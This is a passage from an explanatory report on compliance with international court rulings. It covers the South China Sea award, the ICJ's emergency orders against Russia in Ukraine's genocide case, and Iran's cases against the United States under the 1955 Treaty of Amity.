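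China's foreign ministry replied the same day and exploited that weakness by asking whether the countries supporting the award had given up the zones around their own small islands. The question was awkward for Japan and the United States, which had both signed. The rest of the reply, printed in full in Newsgd's *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up* (2026), repeats the 2014 arguments about sovereignty, boundaries and consent in harsher language. The ministry called the award "nothing but a worthless piece of paper" and refused to accept any claim or action based on it.

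The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued no statement, although the Philippines was chairing it and four of its eleven members have claims in the sea. The Philippines was also the only member to sign the joint statement. ASEAN has never officially recognised the award. Two weeks after the ruling in 2016, its foreign ministers could not agree to mention it, and members reportedly blocked every proposed reference (Teng-Westergaard, 2026, *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling*). ASEAN decides by consensus, so any member can block a statement. That explains its silence, but Vietnam and Malaysia could have signed the joint statement on their own and did not. Both had used very similar legal arguments in their UN notes, so they seem willing to defend their own waters in the award's terms but unwilling to join an American-backed campaign against China.

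### The code of conduct and a second case

ASEAN and China have been negotiating a code of conduct for the South China Sea for about two decades. In 2023 they agreed to finish by the end of 2026, but they have missed that deadline. The Philippine foreign secretary, Ma. Theresa Lazaro, announced on 15 November that negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 80 per cent of the paragraphs. *No South China Sea code under PH's ASEAN chairship* (Galaura, 2026) reports that the figure was about 50 per cent before the Philippines took ASEAN's chair. Singapore takes over in 2027, and Lazaro thinks the talks need another five or six months.

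Most of the difficult issues are in the remaining 20 per cent. Negotiators have not agreed on which waters the code will cover, what its sensitive terms mean or whether it will be legally binding, according to three diplomats cited in ABC News' *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026). They have settled one of the major issues by agreeing to base the code on the 2002 declaration between ASEAN and China (Cepeda, *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*, 2026).

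The award is a problem in these talks too. Lazaro has called it her government's legal baseline, while CRI's *The South China Sea Arbitral Award is the Biggest Stumbling Block* (2026), a commentary from China's state broadcaster, blames it for the deadlock. The 2002 declaration did not prevent the Philippines from starting arbitration in 2013, but a binding code that made negotiation the only way to settle disputes could rule out similar cases.

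The Philippines has talked about a second case for years without filing one. In January 2025 its justice secretary said the government had to decide very soon where to sue over damaged reefs and giant clams, according to Reuters' *Philippines to pick venue soon for second South China Sea case* (2025). By September a government spokesman was calling a new case an option that needed careful study. In November 2026 Rommel Banlaoi, a Filipino security analyst, told a conference in China that officials were preparing documents for a compensation claim but still needed Marcos's approval. 楊 (2026) reported his remarks in the Taiwanese press, in *馬尼拉準備對中國在南海問題提起第二起法律訴訟 環境破壞與經濟損失賠償*.

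Banlaoi named jurisdiction as one of the biggest obstacles to a second case. It should be manageable for a claim about reefs, since China's exclusions do not mention the environment and the first tribunal ruled on the same kind of damage. A claim about ramming and water cannon would be riskier, because China could call the incidents military. A second tribunal could also disagree with the first, and the Philippines would have no obvious way to collect any compensation it won.

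### Did the award fail?

One reading is that power prevailed over law. QOSHE's *10 Years After the Arbitration Ruling, Might Makes Right* (2026), a repost of an article in The Diplomat, argues that Beijing will disregard international law when that suits its interests and that other countries will then have to reconsider their own compliance. The situation at sea supports the first claim. China controls Scarborough Shoal, still has its base on Mischief Reef, and has lost no territory because of the ruling.

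Defenders of the award accept those facts. Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* concedes that China "plainly" did not comply but argues that the ruling helped make the law of the sea the main framework for contesting claims in the region. In *The South China Sea Award China Could Have Absorbed* (2026), the Vietnamese scholar Do argues that China could have kept its claims to the islands and accepted a limited defeat over the water. Because it refused, Do argues, it has to keep proving its control with patrols and water cannon, and each incident gives the Philippines more foreign support. Do admits that other factors, including rivalry between China and the United States, also drove this. Even without an award, China would probably have patrolled these waters, since its fishermen and its neighbours' fishermen want the same fish.

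The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the ruling. The deals that China's neighbours make are better evidence on this than counts of clashes, which cannot settle it because the Philippines now publicises incidents that it used to keep quiet. If the neighbours began to share oil and gas with China in waters that are theirs alone under the award's reasoning, Beijing would be using pressure to gain acceptance of claims that the tribunal rejected. Indonesia came close in November 2024, when President Prabowo Subianto signed a joint statement with Xi that mentioned joint development in areas of "overlapping claims". Indonesia had always denied any overlap, and within days its foreign ministry said that it still did not recognise the nine-dash line.

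No other coastal state has so far formally accepted China's claim to historic rights, which supports the award's defenders. The award is only part of the reason, since several of these governments had rejected the nine-dash line before 2016. But it gave them a detailed ruling to cite, and Indonesia and the Philippines have both cited it.

A vote in January 2027 will give some evidence of whether defying the award has damaged China's standing in ocean affairs. China has offered to host the secretariat of the new High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, in the city of Xiamen. Belgium and Chile are also bidding, and the winner needs two-thirds of the vote. The ballot is secret, so governments that depend on Chinese trade can vote against Xiamen without Beijing finding out. A Chinese win would be evidence against serious damage, although China's offer of generous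 funding could also help explain it. A defeat would be harder to interpret, because governments may prefer Belgium or Chile for unrelated reasons.

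## Emergency orders during a war: Ukraine v. Russia

China built most of its artificial islands during the three and a half years the South China Sea tribunal took to reach its final award. Courts try to prevent such changes during a case by issuing emergency orders, known as provisional measures. On 16 March 2022, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. Russia continued the war but kept taking part in the case, and in December 2025 the court allowed it to bring claims of its own.

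### Why emergency orders bind

The duty to obey these orders rests on *LaGrand*, a 2001 judgment about two German brothers. Arizona had sentenced them to death without telling them they could contact their consulate, and it executed Karl LaGrand on 24 February 1999. Germany sued on 2 March, and the next day the ICJ ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep Walter LaGrand alive until the case ended. The US government passed the order to Arizona's governor without comment and told the US Supreme Court that such orders were not binding. Arizona executed Walter the same day.

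The soft English wording of Article 41 supported the American argument, but the French text uses the stronger *doivent être prises* ("must be taken"). Since both texts have equal authority, the judges looked at the Statute's purpose. The court exists to settle disputes by binding decisions, and a party could defeat that purpose by destroying the subject of the case before the judgment. Britain had argued much the same against Iran in 1951. By thirteen votes to two, the ICJ held that the United States had broken a legal duty by doing so little.

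### What an applicant must show

*Allegations of Genocide* (2022), the International Court of Justice's order against Russia, sets out the current tests for emergency orders. The applicant must first show prima facie jurisdiction, meaning that the treaty it relies on appears to let the court hear the case. The rights it wants to protect must be at least plausible, and the measures it requests must be linked to those rights. It must also show a risk of irreparable harm to those rights, and urgency, meaning a real and imminent risk that the harm will happen before the final decision.

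These thresholds are low because the court has to act within weeks, before it has tested the evidence. It makes no final findings and may later rule that it had no power to hear the case, as it did in Britain's suit against Iran. The judges may also order something different from what the applicant requested.

### Turning a war into a dispute about genocide

Ukraine could not sue Russia directly for breaking the UN Charter's ban on force, because Russia has not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and the Charter has no clause giving the court jurisdiction over disputes about it. But both countries belong to the 1948 Genocide Convention, and Article IX sends disputes about that treaty to the ICJ. Ukraine could use Article IX only because the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine, which had rejected it when they joined the convention in 1954, withdrew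 their reservations in 1989 under Gorbachev.

President Vladimir Putin's claim of genocide connected the treaty to the war. On 21 February 2022 he said that almost four million people in the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine that includes Donetsk and Luhansk, were facing genocide. Three days later he announced a "special military operation" to protect them. On 26 February Ukraine's foreign ministry denied the allegation and called it a pretext for aggression. Ukraine filed its application at 9.30 that evening.

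Ukraine argued that Article I of the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, and to do so in good faith. It said that a government abuses this duty when it invents a genocide and invades to stop it, so the invaded country has a right under the convention not to be attacked. Ukraine asked the judges to declare that it had committed no genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk, that the invasion had no basis in the convention, and that Russia owed reparation.

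Ukraine accused Russia of lying about a genocide, whereas every earlier applicant under the convention had accused the respondent of breaking its obligations over an actual one, as Drummond notes in *Introductory Note to Allegations of Genocide*. Lopez and Worthington (2022) saw the weakness in Ukraine's argument within weeks. In *What's the Status of Ukraine's Case Against Russia at the ICJ?*, they noted that the convention provides for punishing genocide but not for punishing those who misinterpret its terms.

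### The order of 16 March 2022

Russia told the court on 5 March that it would not attend the hearing two days later. Shortly after the hearing closed, its ambassador sent a document arguing that the court had no jurisdiction. Russia said that the legal basis for the invasion was self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and that Putin's speech of 24 February had not mentioned the Genocide Convention. It accused Ukraine of trying to "glue" the convention to a dispute about the use of force. The judges regretted Russia's absence but took the document into account, as the court's practice allows.

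The judges found prima facie jurisdiction because the two governments had publicly disagreed about whether Ukraine was committing genocide and whether Russia could use force to stop it. Russia's reliance on self-defence did not change this, since the same act can give rise to disputes under more than one treaty. The judges had seen no evidence of genocide by Ukraine, and doubted that the convention lets one state use force on another's territory to prevent genocide. Ukraine therefore had a plausible right not to face military operations launched for that purpose. The harm was easy to establish because cities were under bombardment and many people had no food, water or heating.

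The court gave three orders:

- Russia must immediately suspend the military operations it began on 24 February (thirteen votes to two).
- Russia must ensure that armed units it directs or supports, and anyone under its control, do nothing to further those operations (thirteen votes to two).
- Both countries must refrain from aggravating the dispute (unanimous).

Lopez and Worthington point out that the first order went further than Ukraine's request. Ukraine had asked the court to halt operations whose stated purpose was to stop genocide. The judges left out that condition, so Russia could not comply by giving the war a different justification. But the judges also dropped the word "influence" from Ukraine's request about armed groups and refused to make Russia report on its compliance.

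The dissenting judges were Kirill Gevorgian of Russia and Xue Hanqin of China. Gevorgian thought the real dispute concerned the use of force, which the convention does not cover. Xue supported an immediate end to the fighting but did not think the measures were linked to any right under the convention. Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco voted with the majority because of the human tragedy, but he too doubted that the convention's drafters had meant it for a case like this.

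The order came eighteen days after Ukraine filed, which is very fast for an international court. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov rejected it the next day, saying the court needed the consent of both sides. But Russia had consented through Article IX, at least to disputes about the convention. The fighting did not stop, and Russia's veto made it unrealistic to expect the Security Council to enforce the order.

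### The judgment of 2 February 2024

Russia returned to the case in October 2022, when it filed six objections to jurisdiction and admissibility. Thirty-three states asked to intervene, a procedure that lets parties to a treaty tell the judges how they interpret it. The Court accepted all of them at this stage except the United States (International Court of Justice, 2024), which could not intervene on the meaning of Article IX because it has a reservation to that article.

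The judges split Ukraine's case in two. The first part was its request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence of genocide by Ukraine in Donetsk and Luhansk. Russia called this a "reverse compliance request", since applicants normally ask a court to find that the other side broke the law, and said the declaration would have no practical effect. The judges let this request proceed. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* (2024), they answered that a declaration would settle whether Ukraine had respected the convention, and stressed that Russia had taken military action with the stated purpose of stopping genocide. Russia had also conceded at the hearing that its main jurisdictional objection did not apply to this request.

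The second part accused Russia of breaking the convention by making a false allegation of genocide and using force on that basis. The judges upheld Russia's objection to this part by twelve votes to four, according to *International Court of Justice rules that Russia must answer*, a report by the Ukrainian human rights group KHPG. They reasoned that even if Russia had alleged genocide in bad faith and attacked Ukraine on that pretext, this would not in itself violate the duties to prevent and punish genocide. The attack might break other rules of international law, but Article IX gave the court no power to apply them.

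The judgment neither approves the invasion nor decides whether Russia broke the UN Charter. But it removed the second part of the case, which Ukraine most wanted to win and which included its claims for reparation. Even if Ukraine won everything that remains, it would get only a declaration that the evidence does not show it committed genocide.

### What is left of the 2022 order

The emergency order protected Ukraine's plausible right not to be attacked on the pretext of stopping genocide. In 2024 the court found that it could not rule on that right, so it is hard to see what the order's first two measures still protect. When the ICJ has dismissed a whole case for lack of jurisdiction, it has treated the emergency order as ended. It did so in 2011 in Georgia's suit against Russia over racial discrimination, after finding that Georgia had not first tried to negotiate as the treaty required.

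Ukraine can answer that its case is still going. The judges told Russia to suspend operations "pending the final decision in the case", and they did not revoke that order in 2024, although their rules let them revoke or modify an order if circumstances change. Ukraine still treats it as binding. In November 2026 its UN ambassador, Andrii Melnyk, asked the Security Council and the General Assembly to respond to Russia's failure to obey the order, the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN reported. He said Russia's only response was to launch hundreds of missiles and drones each day.

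Formally, Ukraine has a case, but the order to stop the war has probably lost its substantive basis, because a ban on fighting does little to protect a claim about whether Ukraine committed genocide. The ban on aggravating the dispute could survive more easily, but the court has usually been unwilling to impose such a ban without also ordering measures to protect a specific right.

None of this excuses Russia's conduct between March 2022 and February 2024, when the order was plainly in force. The court has found a breach of an emergency order even when the main request failed. In January 2009 it refused Mexico's request to interpret its judgment on the Mexican prisoners, but held unanimously that the United States had broken an order made in the same proceedings by letting Texas execute José Medellín. Ukraine could ask the court to make a similar finding in its final judgment.

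### Russia's counter-claims

In November 2024, according to the International Court of Justice's *Allegations of Genocide* (2025), Russia filed a written defence containing eight counter-claims, which are claims a respondent brings against the applicant in the same case. Russia accused Ukraine of committing and inciting genocide and of failing to prevent, investigate and punish it. On 5 December 2025 the judges admitted the counter-claims by eleven votes to four.

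Article 80 of the ICJ's rules allows it to hear a counter-claim if it has jurisdiction over it and the counter-claim is directly connected with the original claim. The court had jurisdiction because Article IX of the Genocide Convention covers accusations of genocide. The judges found a factual connection because both sides' claims concern the same region, period and alleged acts, and a legal connection because both sides rely on the same treaty and want a ruling on whether Ukraine broke it. UNITED24 Media's *International Court of Justice Grants Russia’s Counterclaim in Genocide Case With Ukraine* quotes the order's point that Russia also planned to use mostly the same evidence for its defence and its counter-claims.

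The most detailed criticism is *ICJ’s Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case*, by Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, who work for a human rights group that litigates over Russia's invasion. They argue that after 2024 Ukraine was asking the court only to clarify Ukraine's own position, whereas Russia wants a finding that Ukraine is responsible for genocide, with the consequences that can follow. Ukraine cannot add matching accusations against Russia at this stage. Judge Ronny Abraham of France, who dissented, thought Russia's submissions looked more like a defence than separate claims. Donets and colleagues add that the court can refuse even a connected counter-claim, since Article 80 says only that it "may" hear one, and that the majority barely considered using this discretion to avoid delay.

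Truth Hounds' *Briefing Memo on the Latest Developments*, written with a Harvard Law School clinic and two other organisations, warns that an aggressor can use counter-claims as a weapon while disregarding provisional measures against it. The ICJ's rules do not stop a party that has disobeyed an order from making claims. Such a bar would be hard to apply fairly in a war where each side accuses the other of breaking the law, but without one, Russia faces no procedural penalty for ignoring the 2022 order.

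The majority had a reasonable practical argument. Russia would have tried to prove genocide anyway to defeat Ukraine's request, so the judges would have had to examine much of the same evidence. Russia could also have started a separate case under Article IX, just as Ukraine could still start one accusing Russia of genocide. There is also a precedent from 1997, when the court let Yugoslavia bring counter-claims in Bosnia's genocide suit. The two sides' claims matched better in that case than they do here, because Bosnia was accusing Yugoslavia of genocide. Yugoslavia withdrew its counter-claims in 2001.

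The critics have a stronger case when they say the court is slow. Ukraine's answer is due on 7 December 2026 and Russia's next pleading a year later, according to *Genocide case*, a report by the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform. Hearings are therefore unlikely before 2028, six years after Ukraine asked the court to urgently reject the allegation.

The court admitted Russia's claim that Ukraine committed genocide but did not decide whether it is true. Russia's foreign ministry nonetheless said that the court had sided with Moscow, the state news agency TASS reported. The court requires fully conclusive evidence before it finds that a state committed genocide. If Russia fails to produce such evidence, Ukraine will have a stronger answer to the allegation than it could have won on its own. Until the court rules, Russian diplomats can say that the world's highest court is examining Ukraine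 for genocide. Russia's representative repeated the accusation at the November 2026 debate in the General Assembly.

Russia has taken part in its case, whereas the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's in 1985 and China never took part in the South China Sea arbitration. Russia has filed pleadings, argued at hearings and, after losing its seat among the permanent judges, named a judge of its own for the case. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia's Judge Ad Hoc* identifies him as Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov. Taking part has already helped Russia, which got the claims about its use of force removed and gained a chance to press claims of its own.

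### Appearing in some cases and staying away from others

Russia had stayed out of an earlier case altogether. In September 2013, after Greenpeace activists tried to climb a Russian oil platform, Russian agents boarded the group's Dutch-flagged ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, and detained all thirty people aboard. The Netherlands started an arbitration under UNCLOS and asked the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg for an emergency order. Russia refused to take part in either proceeding, arguing that it had excluded law enforcement disputes when it joined the convention.

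In November 2013 the Hamburg judges ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in return for a €3.6 million bond. Russia freed the activists within weeks, but under a general amnesty from its own parliament, and the ship left only the following summer. The arbitrators later held that Russia's exclusion, like China's, covered only fisheries and marine research. They found the seizure unlawful and in 2017 awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. Russia did not pay that sum, but in 2019 it settled for €2.7 million, which let it avoid conceding that the tribunal had jurisdiction.

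Russia appeared from the start in Ukraine's other ICJ case, which Ukraine filed in January 2017 under treaties on terrorism financing and racial discrimination. That April the court ordered Russia to lift its restrictions on the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, which Russia had banned after seizing Crimea. The court also ordered Russia to make schooling in Ukrainian available in Crimea and both countries to avoid aggravating the dispute, but Russia kept its ban on the Mejlis.

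The final judgment came on 31 January 2024, two days before the ruling in the genocide case. The judges rejected most of Ukraine's claims but found that Russia had failed to investigate alleged terrorism financing and had discriminated in Ukrainian-language schooling in Crimea. They did not think the ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination, because Russia had imposed it over the political activities of some Mejlis leaders. But they held by eleven votes to four that Russia had broken the 2017 order by keeping the ban in place. A state must therefore obey an emergency order even if the court later sides with it on the underlying dispute.

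The judges also found, by ten votes to five, that Russia had aggravated that dispute by recognising Donetsk and Luhansk as independent and launching the 2022 invasion. The court therefore ruled that the invasion broke a legal obligation, but only one contained in an emergency order about terrorism and discrimination. It declared the violation but awarded no compensation. Melnyk still complains that Russia ignores the 2017 order on the Mejlis, although strictly speaking such orders end with the final judgment.

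Russia also took part in the UNCLOS arbitration that Ukraine began in September 2016 over the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov and the Kerch Strait, naming an arbitrator and replacing him when he died. The unanimous award of 22 April 2026 shows how much a respondent can gain by arguing its case. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Dispute Concerning Coastal State Rights in the Black Sea, Sea of Azov* (2026), Russia persuaded the tribunal that the Sea of Azov and the strait had remained internal waters after the Soviet Union broke up. The rights of passage that Ukraine relied on do not apply in such waters, so its navigation claims there failed. A 2003 treaty between the two countries had guaranteed their ships free movement, but Ukraine had insisted that the treaty did not apply, and the arbitrators would not decide a claim it had not made.

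Russia lost on other points. It argued that its annexation of further Ukrainian regions in September 2022 had created a new sovereignty dispute and ended the tribunal's jurisdiction over the Sea of Azov and the strait. The arbitrators held that later events cannot undo jurisdiction that existed when the case began. They also found that Russia had built the Kerch Strait bridge and laid power cables and gas pipelines without adequately assessing their environmental effects or properly publishing the results.

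The tribunal gave Ukraine a declaration but did not order Russia to stop or pay anything, so the award contains very little that Russia could defy. Babel's *The arbitration tribunal has ruled* reports that both foreign ministries claimed victory. Ukraine's ministry stressed that the arbitrators had treated the Sea of Azov as the internal waters of both countries, not as a "Russian lake".

### How often states obey emergency orders

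Orders addressed to Russia since 2008 suggest that the subject of the order matters more than whether Russia came to court.

| Order | Russia at the hearing? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2008: both states to prevent racial discrimination | Yes | Compliance disputed; the order ended in 2011 |
| *Arctic Sunrise*, 2013: release the ship and crew | No | People freed within weeks, ship the next summer |
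| Crimea, 2017: lift limits on the Mejlis | Yes | Ban kept; the ICJ found a breach |
| Ukrainian naval vessels, 2019: release three ships and 24 servicemen | No | Servicemen freed in a prisoner exchange after three months, ships returned after six |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022: suspend operations | No | War continued |

Russia released people and ships, but late and under another label, such as an amnesty or an exchange. It did not change its policy in Crimea or stop a war. The arbitration over the naval vessels was still under way in June 2026, years after Russia returned the ships (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026).

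Wider studies also find a mixed record. In her 2004 book on compliance with ICJ decisions, Constanze Schulte found much poorer compliance with emergency orders than with final judgments. In a 2023 survey for the blog EJIL: Talk!, Matei Alexianu put compliance with the orders at about half. Such figures depend on how researchers classify late or partial compliance, and they count an order to release a prisoner the same as an order to end an invasion. The court's own findings cover fewer orders but are firmer evidence. Between 2001 and January 2024, it held in at least six cases that a state had broken an emergency order. These states included Uganda, Serbia and Nicaragua as well as the United States and Russia. Small states therefore disobey too, and the usual remedy is a declaration issued years after the emergency.

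## Leaving the treaty that gives the court jurisdiction: Iran v. United States

Russia contested the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in Ukraine's genocide case, but it stayed in the Genocide Convention. The United States went further when Iran sued it. On 3 October 2018 the ICJ ordered the United States to ease some of its sanctions, and the same day the United States announced that it would leave the treaty that gave the court jurisdiction. This did not stop the two cases Iran had already filed, but Iran could no longer use the treaty to sue when American forces attacked it in 2025 and 2026.

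### How a trade treaty came to cover armed attacks

Iran and the United States signed the Treaty of Amity, Economic Relations, and Consular Rights in Tehran in August 1955, when the Shah was an American ally. Most of it concerns trade, property and consuls. Its compromissory clause, Article XXI(2), sends any dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application to the ICJ if diplomacy has not settled it, unless both sides agree to settle it by another peaceful method.

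The United States used the clause first, suing Iran in November 1979 after militants took the staff of the American embassy in Tehran hostage. The court ruled against Iran the following May. Neither government then ended the treaty, although they had broken off diplomatic relations. The treaty became much more important to Iran after the American optional clause declaration lapsed in 1986, because Iran had few other ways to bring the United States to court.

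### Oil Platforms: attacks on commercial sites

*Oil Platforms* is the ICJ's closest precedent for a strike on an industrial site that the attacker says has a military use. The case arose from the last years of the Iran-Iraq War, when both sides were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf. Kuwait feared for its tankers and registered eleven of them in the United States, whose navy began escorting them in July 1987.

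On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near Kuwait harbour. The United States blamed Iran, and three days later its navy attacked the Reshadat and Resalat offshore oil complexes. On 14 April 1988 the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine near Bahrain. Four days later the navy attacked two more complexes, Nasr and Salman. The United States said it had acted in self-defence both times.

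Iran sued the United States in November 1992. The Treaty of Amity contains no ban on force, so Iran relied on the treaty's general promises of peace and fair treatment and on Article X(1), which guarantees "freedom of commerce and navigation" between the two countries' territories. The United States objected that a commercial treaty could not cover a naval battle. In December 1996 the judges ruled that a state can break a treaty by force as well as by decree, but they let Iran proceed only under Article X(1).

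The International Court of Justice delivered its final judgment in *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* on 6 November 2003, more than fifteen years after the attacks. The judges began with the main American defence, Article XX(1)(d), which permits measures "necessary to protect" a state's essential security interests. They held that the court decides for itself whether a measure was necessary. Because the measure here was armed force, the United States also had to show that its use of force met the conditions for lawful self-defence.

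The United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and failed. It argued that Iranian forces had fired the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City* from more than 100 kilometres away. The judges found the evidence insufficient, and added that a missile fired from that distance could not have been aimed at a particular ship. The United States had better evidence about the mine that struck the *Samuel B. Roberts*, because other mines in the area carried serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" that Iran had laid the mine, though they did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence.

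The court also objected to the choice of target. The United States argued that Iran used the platforms to watch shipping and direct attacks on it. The judges found too little evidence of significant military activity there, and noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about the platforms before attacking them. American forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity". The judges were not convinced that the attacks were necessary. They also found the attacks of April 1988 disproportionate, because they were part of a larger operation that sank Iranian warships in response to damage to one American ship, which stayed afloat.

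### Why Iran won no reparation

After rejecting the security defence, the judges still had to decide whether the United States had broken Article X(1). They accepted that the platforms were commercial installations and that destroying oil production meant for export can interfere with freedom of commerce. But the treaty protects only commerce "between the territories" of the two countries, and the judges found that each attack fell outside that protection for a different reason.

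The Reshadat and Resalat platforms were sending no oil to the United States when the navy attacked them, because they were out of production while Iran repaired damage from earlier Iraqi raids. Salman and Nasr had been producing, but President Reagan had banned imports from Iran on 29 October 1987, so by April 1988 no direct oil trade remained to protect. European refineries were selling some products made from Iranian crude to American buyers, but the judges did not count this as commerce between Iran and the United States.

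Iran therefore got no reparation. The US counter-claim over Iranian attacks on shipping failed for much the same reason. The United States accused Iran of more than 200 attacks on neutral ships, but none of the ships in the incidents it relied on was trading between the two countries.

The result shows how much relying on a trade treaty for jurisdiction can distort a case about force. Once the trade link was missing, the amount of damage, the number of people in danger and the quality of the attacker's excuse made no difference to reparation. The United States had itself cut that link before the second attack by imposing an embargo. The judges took the embargo as a fact because Iran had not asked them to rule on its legality. Under a treaty worded like this one, a government that imposes an embargo before it bombs a factory has a better defence than one that continues to trade with the target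 country.

Fourteen judges voted to adopt two findings together, that essential security did not justify the attacks and that there was no breach. Nabil Elaraby of Egypt, one of the two judges who voted against, complained in his *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Elaraby* that the first finding was "truncated". In 1986 the court had said that the United States violated the ban on force against Nicaragua, but in 2003 it said only that a clause in a commercial treaty did not excuse the attacks. The difference probably comes from jurisdiction. In the Nicaragua case, both countries' optional clause declarations let the judges apply customary law directly, while Iran had only the treaty.

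Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, made the opposite complaint, that the passages on self-defence did not belong in the decision because a court that finds no breach has no reason to rule on a defence to it. Kooijmans voted for the result because he agreed with the majority that the attacks had not affected trade between the two countries (*Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans*).

Buergenthal's point is logically strong, and the court could have issued a narrower judgment. But the parties had argued at length about self-defence, and lawyers have since used the judges' analysis of it. In *Interpreting Self-Defense Restrictively*, von Carlowitz, who had been one of Iran's counsel, counts the judgment as the third ICJ decision to read the right to use force narrowly. Under its reasoning, a state that claims self-defence for an attack must prove who attacked it first and why the particular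 target mattered. But the judges did not order the United States to do anything or to pay, so it had nothing to disobey.

### Iran Air 655: payment without a ruling

Iran did better in a case that the ICJ never decided. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued in May 1989, mainly under two civil aviation treaties, and later also invoked the Treaty of Amity. The United States objected to jurisdiction, but in 1994 both governments asked the court to postpone the hearing on the American objections.

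Iran and the United States settled the case in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians killed. The total also covered some unrelated claims. The United States expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability, and the court removed the case from its list.

President Reagan had offered the families compensation within days of the shooting, long before Iran went to court, so the suit does not fully explain the settlement. But the pending case gave the two governments, which had no diplomatic relations, a reason to negotiate and a formal way to end the dispute. The United States could also pay without accepting the court's authority over its navy, much as Russia later paid the Netherlands for the *Arctic Sunrise*.

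### The order of 3 October 2018 and the American exit

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and began to restore the sanctions the agreement had lifted. The agreement has no clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction. On 16 July Iran sued under the Treaty of Amity instead, arguing that the sanctions broke the treaty's promises on trade, property and payments.

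On 3 October the judges unanimously ordered provisional measures. The United States had to remove obstacles to the export to Iran of medicines and medical devices, food and farm products, and the parts and services needed to keep civil aircraft safe. It also had to grant the necessary licences and allow the related payments. The order did not suspend the sanctions as a whole. A few hours later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States was ending the treaty, a decision he called 39 years overdue.

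Article XXIII allowed either side to leave the treaty with one year's written notice. The United States gave notice the same day, so the treaty ended in October 2019. The exit was lawful and, unlike Shultz's letter in the Nicaragua case, complied with the notice period. It left the emergency order in place.

In February 2019, Iran complained that the United States was not carrying out the order, which was meant to protect sick people and airline passengers, and asked the court to demand an explanation. The judges requested information from both governments. After reading the replies, they said they could deal with the question later, if the case reached the merits, according to the International Court of Justice's *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021). As a result, the court did not promptly check whether the order was working.

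The court ruled on the American objections in 2021. Nobody disputed that the treaty had been in force on 16 July 2018, when Iran filed the case, which is the date that counts for jurisdiction. The United States argued that the dispute was really about the nuclear agreement, which it regarded as a political arrangement without legal force. The judges replied that the same act can fall under more than one instrument, so sanctions that ended American participation in the nuclear agreement could also violate the Treaty of Amity.

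The United States also argued that most of the measures targeted companies in third countries that traded with Iran, and that the treaty covered only dealings between Iranians and Americans. The judges rejected all the American preliminary objections but left this argument for the merits, along with the exceptions for nuclear materials and essential security. The argument may still matter, because Iran lost *Oil Platforms* on the ground that the treaty protected only trade between the two countries' territories.

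### What the exit changed in the cases already filed

Iran's other pending suit, filed in June 2016, challenged American laws that let victims of terrorism collect court judgments against Iran from the property of Iranian state companies, even if those companies played no part in the attacks. The largest sum at stake was about $1.75 billion linked to Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank. Two months before Iran sued, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made this money available to victims, including families of the American servicemen killed in Beirut in 1983.

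On 30 March 2023 the court held, by ten votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction over the claims about Bank Markazi, because the treaty protects "companies" and Iran had not shown that the bank's relevant activities were commercial. *Between Procedure and Substance*, an article by a law professor at the University of Tehran, corrects the common misunderstanding that the court ordered the money's return. In 2019 the court had also refused to consider whether the American measures violated Iran's sovereign immunity, because the treaty does not cover such immunity.

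Other Iranian companies did win. According to the International Court of Justice's *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2023), the United States had ignored their separate legal identity, treated them unreasonably, taken their property and interfered with commerce. The judges again rejected the essential security defence. They also rejected the argument that Iran could not sue because its alleged support for terrorism gave it "unclean hands", since that support was too weakly connected to Iran's claims.

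Iran asked the judges to order the United States to stop the violations. They refused because a state has to stop breaking a treaty obligation only while that obligation remains in force, and the American exit had ended the treaty. Iran could therefore get only a declaration and compensation for harm already done. The judges gave the two governments 24 months to agree on a sum, after which either could ask the court to set one.

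That period expired in March 2025. Both cases were still before the court in May 2026, according to *Case A-34*, an analysis by the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street. The same limit on remedies will probably apply in the sanctions case. If Iran wins, the judges may find that the sanctions were unlawful until October 2019 and award compensation for that period, but they would have no treaty obligation on which to base an order to lift the sanctions today. Leaving the treaty limited what Iran could gain from the lawsuits, though it did not free the United States from them.

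### Two more exits, on consuls and embassies

The Vienna conventions on diplomatic relations (1961) and consular relations (1963) each have an optional protocol that gives the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes about the convention. A state can leave a protocol and keep its rights and duties under the convention, as the United States has done twice.

The United States had proposed the consular protocol in 1963, and it relied on both protocols against Iran in the hostages case. By 2003, however, Paraguay, Germany and Mexico had each used the consular protocol to sue it over their nationals on death row. Mexico's case, *Avena*, led to the 2004 judgment on the 51 Mexican prisoners. On 7 March 2005, a week after President Bush had told state courts to carry out that judgment, his government withdrew from the protocol to avoid another such ruling.

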